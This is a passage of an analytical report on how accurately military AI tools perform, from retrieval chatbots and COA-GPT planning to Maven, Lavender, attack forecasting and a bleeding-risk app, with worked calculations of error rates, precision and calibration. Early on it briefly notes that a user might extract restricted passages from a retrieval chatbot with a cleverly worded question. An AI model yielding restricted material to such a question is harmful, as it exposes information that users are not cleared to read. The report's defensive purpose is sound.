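Retrieval has the advantage in every row, but only if someone builds and maintains the features. Deletion is an example. The Brazilian system keeps recent search results for an hour to save time, so its designers had to add a step that clears them whenever someone changes a manual. Without that step, an analyst could get a withdrawn instruction for up to an hour after staff had removed it. Deletion is harder in a forum, because soldiers may have copied the bad advice into their own posts, which stay in the collection after the original has gone.

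If the software searches every document and relies on the language model to withhold restricted passages, a user may be able to extract them with a cleverly worded question. Filtering documents by the user's permissions before the search is safer, because the model then never receives passages the user isn't allowed to read.

Developers can combine fine-tuning and retrieval in one product, and VICTOR may be an example. A model fine-tuned on Army language may understand questions better, while retrieval supplies the facts. But the model can also add something from its weights to an answer otherwise drawn from the cited documents, and a user could easily assume the citation covers all of it.

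### How the errors add up

A retrieval chatbot can fail at several points, and modest failure rates at each point add up. The figures below are invented, since the Army has not published any for VICTOR. Suppose that the collection contains an answer to 90 percent of soldiers' questions. When there is an answer, the search finds it 85 percent of the time. When the search finds it, the model reports it faithfully 95 percent of the time. The share of questions that get a correct answer is then

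0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.727, or about 73 percent.

Each of those rates would look respectable on its own, yet more than a quarter of the questions get no correct answer. What happens to that quarter depends on whether the model admits that it has nothing to go on. Suppose that it declines to answer in half of the cases where the search finds nothing relevant. For 1,000 questions, that gives roughly the following:

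| What happens | Questions | What the soldier gets |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the answer and the model reports it faithfully | 727 | A correct answer |
| The search finds the answer but the model misreports it | 38 | A wrong answer |
| The search finds nothing relevant and the model declines | 118 | No answer |
| The search finds nothing relevant and the model answers anyway | 117 | A wrong or unsupported answer |

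About 155 questions, or 16 percent, get a wrong or unsupported answer. The error rate is slightly higher for a soldier who receives an answer, because the model does not answer every question. Of the roughly 882 answers it gives, about 18 percent are wrong or unsupported.

The general formula makes it possible to compare improvements. Let e be the share of questions that the collection can answer, r the share of those for which the search succeeds, f the share of those that the model reports faithfully, and d the share of failed searches after which it declines. Then

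share wrong or unsupported = e × r × (1 − f) + (1 − e × r) × (1 − d).

If developers raise the search's success rate from 85 to 95 percent, correct answers rise from 73 to 81 percent of all questions and wrong ones fall from 16 to about 12 percent. If they instead leave the search alone but get the model to decline to answer after nine in ten failed searches, wrong answers fall to about 6 percent. Correct answers stay at 73 percent, and more soldiers get no answer. That is a good result for questions about how to approach an unexploded shell, but a poor one for questions about which form to fill in.

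Averages such as an overall score of 73 percent also hide differences between questions. A collection is likely to hold plenty about vehicle maintenance and very little about a jammer that the enemy first used last week. On a new threat, e could be close to zero, and the result would depend almost entirely on whether the model declines to answer.

### When a citation helps

Citations are meant to let soldiers catch such errors, but they help only if soldiers open the sources. In the example, suppose soldiers open the sources for one answer in five, chosen at random. Even if they spot every error when they look, they catch about 31 of the 155 wrong or unsupported answers and miss the other 124. Opening every source would catch far more, but it would use up much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

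The calculation so far assumes that the documents are right. If a tenth of the passages behind the 727 "correct" answers are out of date or were wrong from the start, about 73 soldiers get an answer that accurately repeats a false statement. If they check the source, they will find that it matches the answer, and they may well become more confident in it. Only someone with other information, such as a newer manual or first-hand experience, can catch the error.

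VICTOR's mix of sources makes this harder. The Army has at least approved the text of its doctrine, whereas a forum post is one soldier's account, based perhaps on hard experience and perhaps on hearsay. If nine others repeat the same mistaken tip in their own words, the chatbot may cite ten threads for one person's guess. The Brazilian system removes duplicate passages before it searches them, but only identical ones, so it would keep all ten. If soldiers post the chatbot's answers on the forum, the software can also later retrieve them as evidence.

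A citation would be more useful if it included the date, the kind of document, the unit's circumstances and whether anyone had tried the advice. The database could supply some of this, but usually not whether the advice was tried, because lessons-learned reports often end with a recommendation rather than its result.

### COA-GPT

Soldiers can't check a plan for a river crossing against a manual the way they can check an answer about a radar, because no document contains the right plan. COA-GPT, an experimental tool from the US Army Research Laboratory, uses a language model to write such plans, known as courses of action (COAs). It has a similar purpose to CADET, the rule-based planner from the 1990s.

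Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe the original version in *COA-GPT*. The user gives the software the mission, the terrain and the forces on both sides, as text or with an image of the map. The software adds relevant military doctrine and sends everything to a general-purpose language model, without retraining it. The model returns a plan that assigns tasks to each unit. A commander can then ask for changes in plain English, such as having both helicopter units attack the enemy's aircraft, and the model revises the plan.

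The researchers tested these plans in a version of the video game StarCraft II adapted to resemble a land battle, where friendly forces had to cross a river and defeat the enemy on the other side. They compared COA-GPT with programs that had learned the game by trial and error. COA-GPT produced plans within seconds and earned higher overall scores, and human comments improved its results. But its plans also lost more friendly units than the other programs did.

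The scoring gave points for progress across the river and for destroying enemy units, and took points away for friendly losses, so a plan could score higher even if it lost more friendly units. The researchers had to decide how many points a lost unit was worth, and a commander whose soldiers are in those units may weigh the loss differently. A game enemy is also far more predictable than a real one.

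The tool has changed since then. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a trial of the tool at Project Convergence, a large experiment held at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders at different levels can now draw on a shared map to show the software what they want, which should be less ambiguous than a typed description. Researchers can also swap the underlying model without rebuilding the rest. These changes make the 2024 scores a weak guide to the version that soldiers tried in July.

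In its account, which appeared while the trial was still running, the Army described the benefit as planning in seconds instead of hours or days, but gave no measure of the plans' quality. CADET took about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop, so speed alone is not new. COA-GPT's real advance is that it accepts plain language and sketches, and does not need a programmer to write a rule for every kind of task. However, officers graded CADET's plans against those of human staffs in a blind comparison. A similar comparison for COA-GPT would be more useful to a commander than another figure for speed, especially if it counted expected losses separately.

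Staffs may have to spend the time they save in writing a plan on checking it. A staff that spends hours writing a plan learns which bridge is weak and which unit is short of fuel. Officers who receive a finished plan in seconds still have to find those things out, and a fluent plan gives them few clues about where to look. Amar Marathe, who manages COA-GPT, and his colleagues intend to study how such tools change planning staffs' work and which skills planners will need.

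### Models that run without a network

The strongest language models run in large data centres, and a platoon may have no connection to one. The enemy may be jamming its radios, or the platoon may keep them off to avoid being found. Some intelligence networks have no outside connection, for security. In these settings the model has to run on a computer that soldiers can carry or put in a vehicle.

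The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* quotes a speaker named Anderson, who says that storage and computing power are almost unlimited at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". The Army wants its new command network to let both developers and soldiers fine-tune models for new missions. This could help a unit adapt quickly, but two battalions could also get different answers to the same question, from models that nobody had tested since they were fine-tuned.

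Memory is the main limit on running a model on a portable computer. A model with 14 billion weights needs 28 gigabytes if each weight takes up 16 bits, which is far more than a typical laptop's graphics card can hold. Developers can choose a model with fewer weights or store each weight less precisely (quantisation). At 4 bits per weight, the 14-billion-weight model needs 7 gigabytes, plus some room for the text it is processing.

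Rounding the weights loses information, though often less than one might expect. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2023) reports more than 35,000 experiments. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits was almost always more accurate than a smaller one at higher precision, but going down to 3 bits reduced accuracy. These results are averages on general tests. A small average loss could still mean a serious loss on rare terms and exact numbers, which are common in a radar manual.

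Dantas and colleagues conducted a rare test on military material. They ran three models on a laptop with an 8-gigabyte graphics card and asked them ten multiple-choice questions on the basics of waves and antennas, which the Brazilian manual covers. Four experienced analysts answered the same questions with the manual open. The models had to either give only a letter or justify their choice in two to four lines.

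| | Correct out of 10, letter only | Minutes | Correct out of 10, with justification | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion weights | 8 | 7.1 | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion weights | 8 | 23.7 | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 7 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.4 |

Dantas and colleagues write that their system matched the human score of 8 out of 10, but only the weakest of the four analysts scored that low, and the other three got every question right. The system took 7.1 minutes to give answers without reasons, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. An analyst who wanted reasons to check would wait about three times as long for the system, and DeepSeek-R1 would then be slower than the average human.

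The smaller Llama model fitted on the graphics card and was much faster. The two larger models did not fit, so the laptop had to keep moving data between the card and its main memory. Llama's lower scores are consistent with smaller models being less accurate, but ten questions are too few to measure the difference. A score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, and a score of 5 with anything from 19 to 81 percent. The models also come from different companies, so they differ in more than size.

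Llama dropped from 7 to 5 when it had to explain its choices, which is worrying if the drop is real. The researchers suspect that an early mistake in the explanation led the model to a wrong choice consistent with that mistake. But they also allowed more randomness in the runs with explanations, so the cause is uncertain. If the pattern holds in a larger test, the smallest models would be least accurate when giving the explanations that let a soldier check their reasoning.

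All three models are now old, and newer ones of the same size would probably do better. More importantly, none of the four analysts in the study used the assistant. They worked by hand, and the researchers have planned a second round in which the same people will write a target report with the software's help. Only that round can begin to show whether an analyst with a fallible assistant does better than the three who scored 10 out of 10 with just the manual.

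## Models that recognise targets and predict attacks or injuries

Models that recognise objects or predict events produce statements that are either true or false, such as that a tank is standing under some trees or that a patient is bleeding internally. These should be easier to score than a written plan, and officials, researchers or journalists have published a performance figure for most of the well-known systems. The figures are hard to compare because each comes from a different kind of check.

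### Project Maven

By 2019 US drones in the Middle East had recorded more than 4 million hours of video, and thousands of people labelled and sorted the data for Maven, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Each label is a box around an object, plus the object's type, such as "truck", and the model learns to produce both. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the project.

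Developers then test the model on labelled images that they kept out of the training. Its boxes rarely match a person's exactly, so the developers need a rule for what is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union:

intersection over union = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Suppose the labeller and the model each draw a box 10 pixels by 10, but the model's is 2 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 square pixels and together cover 120, a ratio of 0.67. Many developers count a detection as correct if this ratio is above 0.5. The same model would get a lower score under a stricter rule, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the rule it used for Maven.

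The best-known accuracy figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, they were about 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Other accounts of the same report say that the task was identifying a tank and that the bad conditions were snow. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that a week after combat trials began in December 2017, the first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building in video from one model of drone with about 80 percent accuracy.

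| Setting | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| First combat trials, Middle East, 2017 | about 80% |
| Afghanistan | 70% |
| Philippines | 30% |
| Overall, published in 2024 | about 60% |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | below 30% |
| Human analysts, published in 2024 | 84% |

These numbers show how much the setting matters, but not that Maven got worse after 2017, because the objects and the images changed. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the models had learned to pick out people against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines the background was thick green jungle. The algorithms also performed poorly on Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. This problem is called distribution shift. A soldier has no obvious way to see it on the screen, since the software draws the same kind of box in the jungle as in the desert.

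All of these figures are old, and no newer official figure appears to be public. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so the current models may do much better. In May 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the agency that manages part of Maven, said that its models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. His claim is hard to reconcile with the figures Bloomberg had published three months earlier, unless the two refer to different models or different images. Outsiders are unlikely to find out, because the programme has been exempt from public-records requests for years, as Lawfare notes.

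The percentages also leave out false alarms. If "60 percent" means the software found 60 of every 100 tanks, it could still have mistaken any number of other objects, such as haystacks, for tanks.

Software that recognises a smaller share of targets than a human does can still be useful, because it can go through more video. Suppose 100 tanks appear at different points in a night's video, and an analyst has time to watch a twentieth of it. The analyst will see about five tanks and recognise four. Software that recognises only 60 percent but goes through all of the video will find 60 and draw a box around each. The analyst can then check those boxes and remove any false ones, but this won't find the 40 tanks that the software missed. US officials describe roughly this practice. In February 2024 US forces relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, then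 the technology chief of Central Command, said that Maven found potential targets and people double-checked them.

Those 40 will often be the ones their crews hid best. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets on his front "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open. He is describing drones that steer themselves rather than Maven, but the images are similar, and he sells such drones and has no obvious reason to understate their performance.

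### A model that was confidently wrong

A low success rate does less harm if the software gives low confidence scores to its doubtful detections. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said that an experimental US Air Force targeting model had been right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 percent. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. According to Defense One, which first reported his remarks, the developers had trained the model on images of a single missile from one angle, and it then had to find several missiles from a different angle.

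The same weights produced both the mistaken answer and its confidence score. Training only on side views of missiles gives a model no basis for calibrating its confidence on views from above. An analyst who saved time by looking only at boxes with a score of 90 percent or more would have seen mainly errors.

### Somalia

Scores on labelled images also don't measure whether strikes hit the right people, which is what the military wants. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, looked at US strikes in Somalia, where American forces experimented early with military AI. It found that civilian harm rose when US forces began using AI in targeting, and found no evidence that AI had made targeting more accurate or reduced the harm.

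That is a fair answer to officials who have promised more precise strikes, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the additional deaths. The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, a month before the Pentagon founded Maven, and the number of strikes went up. Those changes could have increased civilian deaths even without the software. To isolate Maven's effect, someone would have to compare similar strikes made with and without its help, and only the military has the records to do that.

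### Attack rates that vary over place and time

A battalion can estimate the danger on each of three roads to a village by dividing attacks by patrols. Estimating danger across a whole country requires a model that gives every place and week its own rate, including places with few records. Zammit-Mangion, Dewar and colleagues (2012), in *Point process modelling of the Afghan War Diary*, built such a model from the US military reports that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The leak contains 76,911 documents from January 2004 to December 2009, written from the viewpoint of US forces. According to *Model trees with topic model preprocessing* (2013), nearly all the detailed information about the events is in written text. The attack model used the location and time of each event, not this text.

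Cseke, Zammit-Mangion and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse Approximate Inference for Spatio-Temporal Point Process Models*, set out the mathematics of a finer version. They cover the map of Afghanistan with triangles and give each corner of each triangle a number for each week. The rate of attacks λ at place s in week t is then

λ(s, t) ≈ exp( x₁(t) φ₁(s) + x₂(t) φ₂(s) + … + xₙ(t) φₙ(s) )

Here x₁(t) is the number at the first corner in week t, and φ₁(s) is the weight of that corner at place s. The weight is 1 at the corner and falls steadily to 0 at the neighbouring corners, so a place between corners gets a mixture of their numbers. The exponential keeps the rate above zero, since a rate of attacks can't be negative.

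As an example with invented figures, suppose the rate at one corner is 4 attacks a week per 1,000 square kilometres, and at the next corner it is 1. The corners' numbers are the logarithms of those rates, 1.39 and 0. Halfway between them, each has a weight of 0.5, so the sum is 0.69 and the rate is exp(0.69), or 2. An area of 250 square kilometres around that point can expect 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 attacks in the week. The chance of at least one attack there is

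1 − exp(−0.5) = 0.39, or 39 percent.

A second equation carries the numbers from one week to the next:

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + random change

A is a large table of numbers that the program estimates from the data. Some entries describe how much violence at a corner persists into the next week, and others describe how much it spreads to neighbouring corners. In some places attacks repeat without spreading, in others they repeat and spread, and in others they move away. The table can describe all of these patterns because its entries for Helmand can differ from those for Kabul.

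To fit the model, the program looks for rates that make the recorded events likely. The likelihood is proportional to

exp(−total number of attacks the model expects) × λ at the first recorded attack × λ at the second × …

Each recorded attack raises the estimated rate at that place and time. The first factor lowers the rate everywhere, and in places without records nothing offsets this. The formula therefore counts a week without reports as a week without attacks.

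### What the test on 2010 showed

Zammit-Mangion and colleagues fitted their model to the logs up to the end of 2009, used it to predict the growth in insurgent activity in 2010, and compared the prediction with reports from the Afghanistan NGO Safety Office, which warned aid workers of danger. This is a better test than most in this field because the reports came from a different organisation with its own sources.

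The most quoted example is the northern province of Baghlan, where the safety office counted 100 incidents in 2009 and 222 in 2010. The model's middle estimate for 2010 was 228, according to Mother Jones' *Afghan War Games*. Across 32 provinces, the predictions also correlated strongly with the actual counts. Guido Sanguinetti, one of the researchers, pointed out that the model had no information about military plans or political initiatives, although tens of thousands of additional US troops arrived in 2010.

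The model also estimates how uncertain its forecasts are, which is an advantage over a map of red dots. Sanguinetti said in Science News' *Afghanistan on 240 incidents a week* that commanders might act differently if they knew a forecast was very uncertain.

But Baghlan is only one of 32 provinces, and presumably one of the better predictions. A strong correlation across provinces is also easier to get than it sounds, because Helmand had far more attacks than quiet provinces in almost every year. A forecast that each province would have the same number of attacks as the year before would correlate well too. The widely quoted results don't show how much the model improves on that simple forecast.

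A yearly count for a province is also of little use to a convoy. Mother Jones opens its report with an imagined scene in which an analyst warns a column of vehicles of an ambush in roughly twelve hours. The Baghlan forecast of 228 incidents is an average of 0.62 a day, so the chance of at least one somewhere in the province on a given day is about 46 percent. If the province had 100 equally dangerous stretches of road, the chance on any one of them would be about 0.6 percent. John O'Loughlin, a geographer at the University of Colorado, told Science News that the province-level predictions were still informative, and they probably were for someone deciding where to send field hospitals the following year.

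The finer version narrows the gap somewhat. The 2012 model worked at a scale of around 100 kilometres, while Cseke and colleagues used triangles with sides of 7 to 22 kilometres, the smallest where most people live. Their grid had 9,398 corners and covered 313 weeks, and the program estimated the rates in only a few hours on an ordinary computer. But there were little more than 70,000 events for almost 3 million combinations of corner and week, about one for every 40, so most of the fine detail on such a map comes from smoothing between neighbours.

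In a trial on Helmand, researchers compared a model in which violence could spread between neighbouring places with one in which it could not. The first model gave better one-week-ahead predictions in most weeks. However, the researchers seem to have fitted both models to the same weeks they used to compare them, which would favour the more flexible model. Their map also showed all three airports in the area as sources of violence, which they found unsurprising given the importance of airbases. Airbases may also have many soldiers nearby to report incidents, so some of the apparent spread could be due to differences in reporting.

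More recent models often use public data. *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024) applies a Hawkes process to four South Asian countries: Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. In a Hawkes process every place has a background rate, and each event raises the rate nearby for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. In simplified form,

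λ(s, t) = background rate at s + the sum of the effects of all earlier events on place s at time t.

The model is meant for live monitoring and short-term forecasts, which are closer to what a patrol needs. Its data come from ACLED, a public database of conflict events that relies heavily on news reports, so gaps in those reports carry over to the model. When an event is missing, the model also leaves out the rise in danger that should have followed it.

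### Raven Sentry

From 2019, US intelligence officers in Afghanistan developed Raven Sentry, a tool that warned of attacks on district and provincial centres. It combined records of past attacks with open-source information, including the weather and the brightness of the moon. In *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the Army journal Parameters, Thomas Spahr of the US Army War College reports that the tool was about 70 percent accurate by October 2020. He considers it about as accurate as human analysts and much faster. The work ended when US forces left in 2021.

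The tool's main benefit was probably its speed, because US forces were shrinking and fewer analysts remained to read the incoming reports. If the tool could do as well as the analysts who had left, it made the remaining soldiers safer.

If the 70 percent means that 70 of every 100 warnings came true, it doesn't show how many attacks the tool missed. A tool that gave 100 warnings, 70 of them correct, would have missed 30 attacks if there were 100 in that period, and 630 if there were 700. A commander who treats the absence of a warning as a sign of safety needs to know what share of attacks the tool misses.

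Warnings can also change what they predict. If the tool warns of an attack on a district centre, the garrison may call for reinforcements, and the Taliban may see them and stay away. The warning has then prevented an attack but is counted as a false alarm. A warning can also make the tool look more accurate if it brings in extra patrols that find fighters they would otherwise have missed. A test free of these effects would need some warnings that nobody acted on, and few officers would agree to withhold a warning from soldiers in danger.

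### Scoring people

Some systems score people instead of places. The US National Security Agency ran an early one called Skynet. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe how it reportedly collected call and movement records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and used machine learning to look for couriers carrying messages for terrorist groups. It gave everyone in the data a score. Such scores informed drone strikes, though they were probably only one part of the process.

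Lavender, the Israeli system, reportedly works on a similar principle. Almost everything public about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army trained the system on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which features these people shared, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often, and then scored other residents of Gaza from 1 to 100. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

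According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected about two weeks into the war. They agreed with the system in about 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved wide use of its lists. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly selected about 3,700 of them.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify terrorists and says it reviews targets carefully before each strike, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN's reporting. It has also described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without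 access to the army's systems, but concludes from the evidence that Israel has used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The army's denial and the magazine's account may be closer than they sound, because a database that ranks people by suspicion could be used either to cross-check intelligence or to choose targets, depending on what officers did with the ranking.

The 90 percent figure, even if correct, depends on what the checkers meant by affiliation. One of the officers told +972 Magazine that the people who trained the system used "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the training examples included civil defence workers, who rescue people and put out fires. Hamas governed Gaza, so many people worked for it without fighting.

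A rescue worker may call the same colleagues at all hours, move quickly to places that have just come under attack, and change phones when one breaks. If the training examples label this person as an operative, the program adjusts its weights until that pattern gets a high score. The system will then also give high scores to other rescue workers, including many who were not in the training examples, so a few hundred loosely applied labels can put thousands of additional people on a list.

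The sample check might not catch the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that of every 100 people the system marks, 72 are fighters, 18 work for the civil defence or a ministry, and 10 have no connection to Hamas. Given the same output, checkers who use the trainers' loose definition will count 90 of the 100 as correct, while checkers who accept only fighters will count 72. Among 37,000 marked people, that would mean 3,700 errors under the loose definition and more than 10,000 under the strict one.

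Accuracy also depends on where people set the threshold on the 1-to-100 score for marking someone as a militant. The magazine's sources described pressure to produce more targets and a willingness to lower the threshold to get them. The people this adds have lower scores, so they are more likely to be mistakes, and a sample from before the change overstates the accuracy of the longer list. The check also covered only people the system had marked, so it gave no information about the militants the system had missed.

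### Predicting which casualties are bleeding

Medical models have by far the best published tests of the systems covered here, because hospitals find out what was wrong with most of their patients, regulators scrutinise the models, and journals expect papers to report sample sizes and margins of error. Bleeding is the leading cause of preventable death on the battlefield, and a medic with several wounded soldiers and one helicopter has to guess which of them are bleeding internally.

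The US Army's APPRAISE-HRI is a phone app that helps with this guess. It receives heart rate and blood pressure from a monitor, discards readings that look unreliable, and rates the casualty's risk as level I (low), II (average) or III (high). Lagasse (2024), in *VITAL SIGNS*, explains that the app calculates risk with a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This method is very simple by current standards, and it lets other people inspect how the app reaches its answer.

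The training data came from two civilian air ambulance services, in Houston and Boston, and the emergency department of a civilian hospital in Boston. The team collected data on 2,688 patients and excluded 1,029 of them. *APPRAISE-HRI* (2023) reports the results for the remaining 1,659, of whom 198 were bleeding. The team later tested the finished software on 5,895 new patients, 543 of them bleeding, from emergency departments and ambulances on the way to hospital.

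The results of both tests are likelihood ratios. A ratio of 5.75 for level III means that bleeding patients were 5.75 times as likely as other patients to be at that level. The last column below shows the share of patients at each level who were bleeding, calculated from the second test's ratios and its overall bleeding rate of about 9 percent.

| Level | Ratio in first test (95% interval) | Ratio in second test | Approximate share bleeding in second test |
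|---|---|---|---|
| I, low | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43) | 0.18 | 2% |
| II, average | 1.00 (0.85 to 1.15) | 0.70 | 7% |
| III, high | 5.75 (3.57 to 7.93) | 6.88 | 41% |

The calculation for level III starts from the odds of bleeding in the whole group, 543 to 5,352, or 0.101. Multiplying by 6.88 gives odds of 0.698, which is a probability of 41 percent (0.698 / 1.698). The app is useful for deciding whom to look at first, but more than half of the level III patients in that test were not bleeding. Bleeding is more common among soldiers with blast and gunshot wounds, so the share of patients who are bleeding would be higher at all three levels, including "low".

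The second test came out about as well as the first, which is reassuring because models often do worse on new patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the app in April 2024, after sending the team 26 questions about it. The clearance covers "situational awareness" about patients who may be bleeding. Medics are not supposed to use the app to diagnose or direct treatment.

The main doubt is whether these results would hold in combat. Soldiers are typically younger and fitter than trauma patients in Boston, and young, fit people can lose a lot of blood before their blood pressure falls. Medics may also have given a wounded soldier painkillers that change the heart rate. The study also excluded 38 percent of the original group, and some of the unreliable readings came from the stress of transport by air ambulance. Readings from a casualty in the back of a moving truck are unlikely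 to be more reliable, so the app may often have too little good data to give an answer.

In the first study, a patient counted as bleeding if the records showed a suitable injury and the patient received at least one unit of red blood cells within 24 hours. Doctors decide on transfusions partly by looking at heart rate and blood pressure, the same signs that the app uses, so the model may partly have learned to predict what doctors would do. Patients who bled to death before anyone could start a transfusion would not count as bleeding, although they are the ones it is most important for the app to find.

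### Combat records and simulated casualties

The Department of Defense Trauma Registry could supply data from combat. *Validation of the age-adjusted shock index for pediatric casualties* used it to study children whom US military teams treated in Iraq and Afghanistan between January 2007 and January 2016. The shock index is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two pressure readings. A high value is a warning sign of dangerous blood loss. The age-adjusted version accounts for small children's faster heart rates. A medic can calculate the index by hand, and it is not a machine-learning model, but the study shows that researchers can use data from people with war wounds to test a rule for identifying bleeding patients.

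Nobody seems to have published a machine-learning model built on this registry in 2025 or 2026. One likely reason is that APPRAISE-HRI needs continuous readings from a monitor, while staff compile the registry from charts and cards, so it is more likely to hold only a few values for each patient. Civilian ambulance records have continuous readings, but from civilians rather than military casualties.

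Jin, Frock and colleagues (2024), in *AI algorithm for personalized resource allocation and treatment of hemorrhage casualties*, trained a neural network to help medics who have several bleeding casualties and too little fluid for all of them. It uses the first 10 minutes of a casualty's vital signs to predict how the casualty would respond over the next 60 minutes to different amounts of fluid. A program then chooses the best way to share out the supply. No hospital could run that experiment on real people, and simulation is one way around this problem. The casualties came from a computer model of the heart and lungs. However, the researchers also tested the method on simulated emergencies, so the test would not reveal an error in that model.

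*Artificial intelligence in trauma care* cites a review of 25 machine-learning models of bleeding, in which several types scored above 0.9 for area under the curve. This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bleeding patient than to a randomly chosen patient who is not bleeding, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the studies had no external validation, which means testing a model on patients from somewhere else. A model that scores above 0.9 could also still give a medic many false alarms, depending on where its developers set the threshold for an alarm.

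Unlike most of these models, APPRAISE-HRI has been tested on new patients, and it passed. Its published tests compared the app's risk levels with hospital records. They did not measure whether medics with the app sent the right casualties to the helicopter more often than medics relying on their own judgement.

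## How accuracy is tested, and what the tests can show

A warning system can fail by missing a threat or by raising a false alarm, and testers need a separate measure for each. They first sort every case into one of four groups: true warnings, false alarms, missed threats, and quiet cases in which the system rightly gave no warning. They then calculate

precision = true warnings / (true warnings + false alarms)

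recall = true warnings / (true warnings + missed threats)

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + quiet cases)

Precision is the share of warnings that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that the system warns about. A system that warns about every road every day would have 100 percent recall, and developers can raise precision by having it warn only in the most obvious cases. A commander therefore needs both numbers. The 70 percent figure published for Raven Sentry, the attack-warning tool in Afghanistan, could be either precision or recall.

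Many systems also give a probability, and testers check its calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for every score p,

share of cases with score p in which the event happened = p

To check calibration, testers group similar scores and compare them with what happened. If a model gave 200 roads a 30 percent chance of attack, about 60 of them should have been attacked. If only 20 were, the model overstated the danger threefold. By this measure, the US Air Force's "confidently wrong" missile model was off by 65 percentage points. But a well-calibrated model can still be useless. A model that gives every road the same long-run average chance of attack every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a road.

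### Rare ambushes and false alarms

Suppose a force watches 100 roads for 100 days, a total of 10,000 route-days, and ambushes occur on 100 of those route-days. Its warning system catches 90 percent of the ambushes and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the route-days without one.

| | Ambush | No ambush | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
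| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings are correct, a precision of about 15 percent, and 10 ambushes hit convoys that had received no warning. The system is right on 95 percent of route-days, while a program that never gave a warning would be right on 99 percent.

The system is still useful. The chance of an ambush is 1 percent overall, but 15 percent after a warning and about 0.1 percent without one. A commander who adds an escort after each warning needs escorts on fewer than 6 percent of route-days and has one in place for nine in ten ambushes. Cancelling the convoy after each warning would be much harder to justify, because it would stop 495 safe trips.

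The base rate, which is how common ambushes are before the system gives any warning, has a large effect on precision. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision is 67 percent in a district where ambushes occur on 10 percent of route-days, and about 2 percent where they occur on 0.1 percent. Developers often build test sets with equal numbers of attacks and quiet days because attacks are rare in the full records. This system's precision on such a set would be 95 percent. At the original base rate of 1 percent, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 5 percent of safe route-days to 0.9 percent for half of the warnings to be real.

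### Later months, other units, new places

The simplest way to test a model is to set aside a random fifth of the records, train on the rest and test on that fifth. With operational data, this usually makes the model look more accurate than it is. If the same group of fighters attacks a road on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the model trains on Monday and Wednesday, it can easily predict Tuesday's attack. The problem is worse with drone video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a random split puts near-copies of the test images into the training set.

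Patrols need forecasts of what will happen next, so testers should train the model on earlier records and test it on later ones. For example, they could train it on records up to June and test it on July, then add July and test it on August. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues' forecast of attacks in Afghanistan in 2010 was a test of this kind. Testers also have to use the records as they stood at the time. If a clerk added the casualty count to an incident report two days later, a model tested on the finished report would be using information that no duty officer had at the time.

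Units differ in how they write reports. A model may learn to associate an abbreviation with attacks only because the brigade that used it served in Helmand, where attacks were common. It will then do well on other reports from that brigade and badly on reports from the brigade that replaces it. Testers can detect this by keeping all reports from some units, and from some provinces, out of the training data and testing the model on them. Such a test is smaller than it looks, because 5,000 reports from five unseen battalions show how well the model does on only five new battalions.

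### Three hundred trials without a failure

Tests that find no failures are also easy to over-read. If a system truly fails in 1 percent of cases, the chance that it gets through 300 trials without a failure is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5 percent.

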